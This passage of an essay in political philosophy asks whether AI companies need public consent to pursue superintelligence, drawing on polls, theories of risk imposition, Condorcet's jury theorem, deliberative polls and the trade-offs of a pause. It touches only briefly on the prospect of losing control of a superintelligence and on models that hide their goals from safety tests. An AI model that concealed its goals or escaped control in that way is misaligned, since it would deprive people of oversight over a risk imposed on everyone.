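Polling gives the third premise some support. In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2024), 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and only 23% thought it was a good idea. People who hadn't heard of the plan can't have agreed to it. Using a chatbot doesn't imply agreement either, since someone can want help with a letter without wanting the chatbot's maker to build something smarter than humanity.

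A defender of the companies could reply that elected governments know what the companies are doing and allow it. In a free country, people don't normally need the public's permission to do something legal. This is a serious reply for Americans, who can elect a different Congress. But about 96% of the people at risk live outside the United States and can't vote there.

In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such disruptive technology. He thinks citizens should be able to decide whether they want such systems built at all, and that holding each finished system to strict standards isn't enough.

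### The risks people already impose on each other

As it stands, the first premise would rule out much of ordinary life. Every driver slightly raises pedestrians' risk of death without asking their permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk observes that if everyone had to agree, each resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving. Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would also have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer.

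So consent must be necessary for some risks and not for others, as McCarthy holds in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. But any cut-off based on the size of the risk looks arbitrary. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it is hard to see why imposing even a very small risk of harm wouldn't. Size also doesn't separate AI from driving. Americans have roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road crash, so someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% thinks it endangers each American about as much as the roads do. Unlike extinction, though, road deaths leave survivors who can build safer cars.

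*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition (2024)* suggests that how risky an act is may depend on what would normally happen, as well as on the probability of harm. For example, a careful driver might kill someone because of a freak tyre failure. Someone who drives blindfolded down a street that is nearly always empty may be no more likely to kill anybody, but if they did, it wouldn't take an unusual event to explain the death. Building a superintelligence would be more like driving blindfolded if losing control of it would be equally unsurprising, given how developers now train AI. Researchers disagree about whether losing control would be that unsurprising.

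The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed another approach, which is to ask whether the risk is part of a fair exchange. I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine, and we both get to travel. AI companies can say they offer a similar bargain, because everyone could benefit from new medicines. However, a few people decide how much risk to take and collect most of the profit. A supporter of a ban argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless countries develop superintelligence under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains. McCarthy also thinks that people who harm others by imposing a risk on them must compensate them in at least some cases, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

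The premise is more plausible if it says that nobody may impose a risk of irreversible catastrophe on everyone unless people have collectively accepted that risk as part of a fair exchange. This version allows driving and doesn't give any individual a veto. Häggström reaches a similar position and says that collective consent would require a well-informed electorate and elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met. In the 2026 midterms, AI was still far from central to most voters' decisions.

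### What "strong public buy-in" would mean

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*.

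Scientists and the public would each have a veto under this proposal. Even if a poll showed 90% support for building superintelligence, the prohibition would stay in place as long as scientists disagreed about its safety. The public could also refuse a superintelligence that scientists all agreed was safe, perhaps because people didn't want to depend on machines that outperformed them at everything.

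The statement doesn't say what would count as buy-in. It could mean 60% support in an American poll, a referendum in every country with a major AI company, or a vote at the United Nations. The vagueness lets people with very different ideas of consent sign, which helps if the aim is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The introduction quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes the aim that way. Anyone who turned the statement into a law would have to choose between those ideas of consent.

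In its announcement, the institute treats a poll as nearly settling the question. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre says there that AI developers haven't asked humanity whether this is OK, and that "We did". The institute had asked 2,000 American adults. Max Tegmark, its president, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible".

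The signatories also require public agreement to lift the prohibition but not to introduce it. The consent argument supports this difference, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on others, while people who ask it to stop are only refusing that risk. But a prohibition also uses state power, and the companies and customers it restricts are entitled to a justification too. Only 21% of American voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI when they could choose mandatory safety standards instead, so if a policy needs strong public buy-in before it starts, a ban may not have it either.

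Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. This is probably closer to what most people want, though it leaves the companies and their critics to argue over which measures are adequate.

### The competence objection

Perhaps the public shouldn't decide AI policy. In his 1922 book *Public Opinion*, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to the pictures of the world in their heads, which are often crude or wrong, because modern society is too large and complicated to know directly. He wanted independent experts to supply officials with facts. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He thinks citizens' political ignorance or incompetence can justify denying them power over others. He defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to more knowledgeable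 people, perhaps through extra votes.

The objection that the public knows too little has some force for AI policy, because few people have worked through the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* but knows nothing about how developers train AI seems a poor judge of whether a shutdown test will work.

One answer, proposed by the philosopher Thomas Christiano, is for citizens to choose a society's aims while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. For AI, citizens could decide how much risk of extinction they would accept for faster medical progress, and engineers could design the safety tests. This arrangement might suit the public. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, with national government agencies a close second.

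People can't determine how much risk is acceptable just by knowing more about AI. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of extinction from AI of up to 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson's expertise helps him judge whether the risk is above 2%, but a bus driver who would accept only 0.1% isn't making a technical error.

Experts would still have to explain what such a number implies. Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If 35 models each had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

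1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

A citizen who agreed to 2% for each model might be horrified by the total.

Aims and means are also hard to separate. Suppose citizens aim to limit the risk to 0.1%, but half the experts put the risk from the next model at 0.01% and the other half put it at 10%. That aim doesn't determine whether a company may release the model. Citizens would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof, which Häggström places on the developers.

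Another reply to Brennan is that public ignorance is as much a reason to discount support for AI development as to discount fear of it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* attributes much of the public's lack of alarm to a failure to understand exponential growth. If ignorance is a reason to ignore the 48% of Americans who wanted to pause AI development in September 2026, it is also a reason to ignore the 31% who wanted to continue. Ignorance also helps the consent argument, since a doctor can't normally operate on a patient who doesn't understand the operation and justify it by saying that the patient never objected.

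Choosing experts to rule would also be hard. Many of those who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that sell them, and independent researchers disagree about the danger. Officials don't inspire much confidence either. In 2023 polling cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 63% of Americans and 66% of Britons thought government regulators understood new technologies too poorly to regulate them effectively.

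Being right doesn't automatically give an expert the right to give orders. A nutritionist, for example, may know exactly what a client should eat and still have no right to control the client's diet. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance (2026)*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff doesn't dispute experts' knowledge, but he denies that it gives them political authority.

To answer part of this, Brennan has suggested a system in which everyone votes and takes a test of political knowledge, and officials then calculate what the same electorate would have chosen if it were fully informed. The calculation is similar to those of Bartels and Althaus and has the same weakness, because people who know more also differ from other people in ways no survey has measured. The result would also depend on who wrote the test. Researchers who fear extinction and researchers who dismiss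 the risk would probably write different tests and get different estimates of what an informed electorate would choose.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Some defenders of democracy think the public will often decide well even if most voters know very little. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. He proved that if each voter has the same chance of being right, above half and independent of the other voters, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and it becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

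For 101 voters who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least 51 are right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The table shows the results of the same calculation for groups of different sizes.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
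|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Small differences in individual accuracy therefore become huge ones in a large group. It makes sense to ask as many voters as possible if each is slightly more accurate than a coin toss, but if they are slightly less accurate, asking a large number almost guarantees the wrong answer. Nobody knows which column describes the public on AI, because there are no past cases of human extinction to check the public's answers against.

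The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a particular safety test would catch a model that hides its goals. There may be no correct answer to how much danger people should accept to get better medicine, so the theorem may not apply to the choice of aims that Christiano would leave to citizens.

The assumption of independence is the hardest to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots don't make voters independent in the required sense, because voters share evidence, ideas and other influences. If one newspaper story misleads a million readers, they will tend to make the same mistake.

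Even a little copying is enough to ruin the result. Suppose that millions of voters are each right 55% of the time when they think for themselves, and so is a party leader. One voter in ten simply copies the leader. When the leader is wrong, the only voters who are right are 55% of the other nine-tenths:

0.9 × 55% = 49.5%

That is just under half, so the majority is wrong whenever the leader is wrong. Even with millions of voters, the majority is right only 55% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. Many Americans seem to follow their party's leaders on AI, so a big majority may contain very few independent judgements.

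The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who co-wrote the proposal for a global assembly on AI, defends the public's judgement differently. She draws on the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a varied group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, where someone with a different approach may be able to make progress. On permanent dictatorship, for example, soldiers and people who have fled authoritarian states may notice dangers that a group of AI researchers would miss.

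Critics doubt that Hong and Page's result can support so much. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem has little mathematical content and supports no conclusions about real groups of people. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects on moral grounds. If democracy were valuable because it leads to the right answer, she argues, citizens ought to defer once somebody has found it. She thinks citizens are entitled to a justification for the laws they live under and shouldn't be treated merely as sources of information.

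Landemore's argument also gives little support to opinion polls. Varied groups do well because their members exchange ideas, but a pollster adds up answers from people who never meet.

### Can a few hundred people speak for everyone?

A deliberative poll brings people together, which is why Fishkin thinks its results deserve more weight than those of an ordinary poll. A government that followed a deliberative poll would be acting on informed opinion rather than answers given on the spot.

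Deliberation could also make majorities more reliable. In a hypothetical example from *Supplement to Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021), people are more likely to be right than wrong in 30% of situations before they deliberate and in 70% afterwards. The majority in a very large group would therefore go from being right about 30% of the time to about 70%. But everyone at a deliberative event reads the same briefing, so a misleading one would bias them all in the same direction.

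The main weakness of deliberative polls is that hardly anyone takes part. A poll of 600 Americans would leave out more than 99.999% of adults. Those adults didn't choose the 600, can't remove them and may not know that the poll took place. Few people would call a country a democracy if it picked its dictator by lottery, even if everyone had an equal chance of being picked. So although Fishkin can reply that random selection gives everyone an equal chance of being included, that doesn't by itself make a deliberative poll democratic.

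The people left out may also disagree with the result for good reasons. If 60% of the public wanted a pause but only 35% of a random sample still wanted one after a weekend of discussion, a government that dropped the pause would have to tell the majority that people like them had changed their minds. Lafont objects that citizens would have to defer blindly to a group whose reasoning they didn't share. The government could publish the arguments that persuaded the sample, but other citizens would need time to consider them too.

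Ireland dealt with this problem by combining a small assembly with a national vote. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected members recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change needed to allow it. The assembly helped frame the question, but its recommendation had no legal force until parliament and the voters acted. An American assembly on AI could only advise Congress, which would still have to pass a law.

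### Decisions nobody can reverse

If the Irish come to regret their decision, they can hold another referendum. People who lose a vote accept majority rule partly because they can try to persuade others and win next time. Human extinction or a permanent dictatorship would remove that chance for everyone, and citizens who had agreed to the risk could no longer withdraw their consent.

This matters even if a large majority agrees at first. Locke thought that consent applied to how a government performs as well as how it begins. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. The same reasoning applies to a vote for a permanent dictatorship. If 80% of a country voted to give all power to a wise ruler with an unbeatable robot army, the vote would give the ruler no good claim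 to rule people who changed their minds a year later.

A vote for permanent dictatorship would give the ruler even less claim over people born after the vote, who would have to live under the regime without having had a say. Extinction is a harder case, since the people it would prevent from being born would never exist to object. Some philosophers conclude that these people would not be wronged, while others think preventing all future lives would be the worst part of extinction.

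Häggström shows how much the expected loss from extinction depends on whether we count future people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths (8 billion × 0.000001). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's cautious estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. But Häggström now considers counting future people an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act. His argument about consent doesn't depend on future people either.

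No poll can include people who don't exist yet. A government could appoint someone to speak for them, but they couldn't choose that person or object to the advice that person gave. People alive today can at most avoid decisions that would leave later generations unable to choose for themselves.

Irreversibility also strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is conclusive. The precautionary principle, which governments endorsed in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, allows measures against a danger to health or the environment that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but haven't proved. It includes no rule for how much people should give up for the sake of caution.

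Some philosophers ask whether an enormous threat could justify bypassing democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question arises when there is strong evidence about what to do and the democratic process is failing. Even someone who thinks emergency rule can be legitimate should hesitate to support it for AI, because experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. A government that took emergency powers to control AI could also make a permanent dictatorship more likely, particularly if it kept the most powerful systems for itself.

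### The people who can't wait

Opponents of a pause can also appeal to consent. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might find treatments that would save some of them. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. People who died during a pause wouldn't have agreed to it, and their deaths would be as irreversible as extinction.

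A rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Counting only people alive today, a delay saves more lives than it costs if it is shorter than

(reduction in the chance of extinction × 8 billion) / deaths per year that AI would prevent

Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or 6 million a year. If waiting lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, so a delay of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile. If waiting lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, the limit would be about 16 months. These inputs are guesses. Counting future generations would favour a longer delay, while Aaronson's point that AI might prevent other catastrophes favours a shorter delay.

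The calculation also hides differences between people. A 75-year-old with incurable cancer could reasonably want AI companies to hurry, even at a 5% risk of extinction, while a healthy 20-year-old might not accept that risk. If everyone had to agree, these two could block both going ahead and pausing, so individual consent can't settle the matter and people need some way of deciding together.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a company that builds a dangerous system threatens people who want nothing to do with it, whereas a legislature that delays AI doesn't give anyone cancer. This seems right, and it means that the company has more to justify. But a ban may actively stop a willing company from developing a drug that a dying patient would gladly take, and a poll result isn't enough to justify that to the patient.

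Another advantage of a pause is that a government can end it, though a long one could be difficult to undo. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than the current path does. An agency with the power to inspect the world's most powerful computers might be reluctant to give that power up. Legislators could reduce this danger by making any halt expire unless they voted to renew it. Voters could then reconsider as they learned more about the risk and the harm caused by waiting, although this would not help patients who had died in the meantime.
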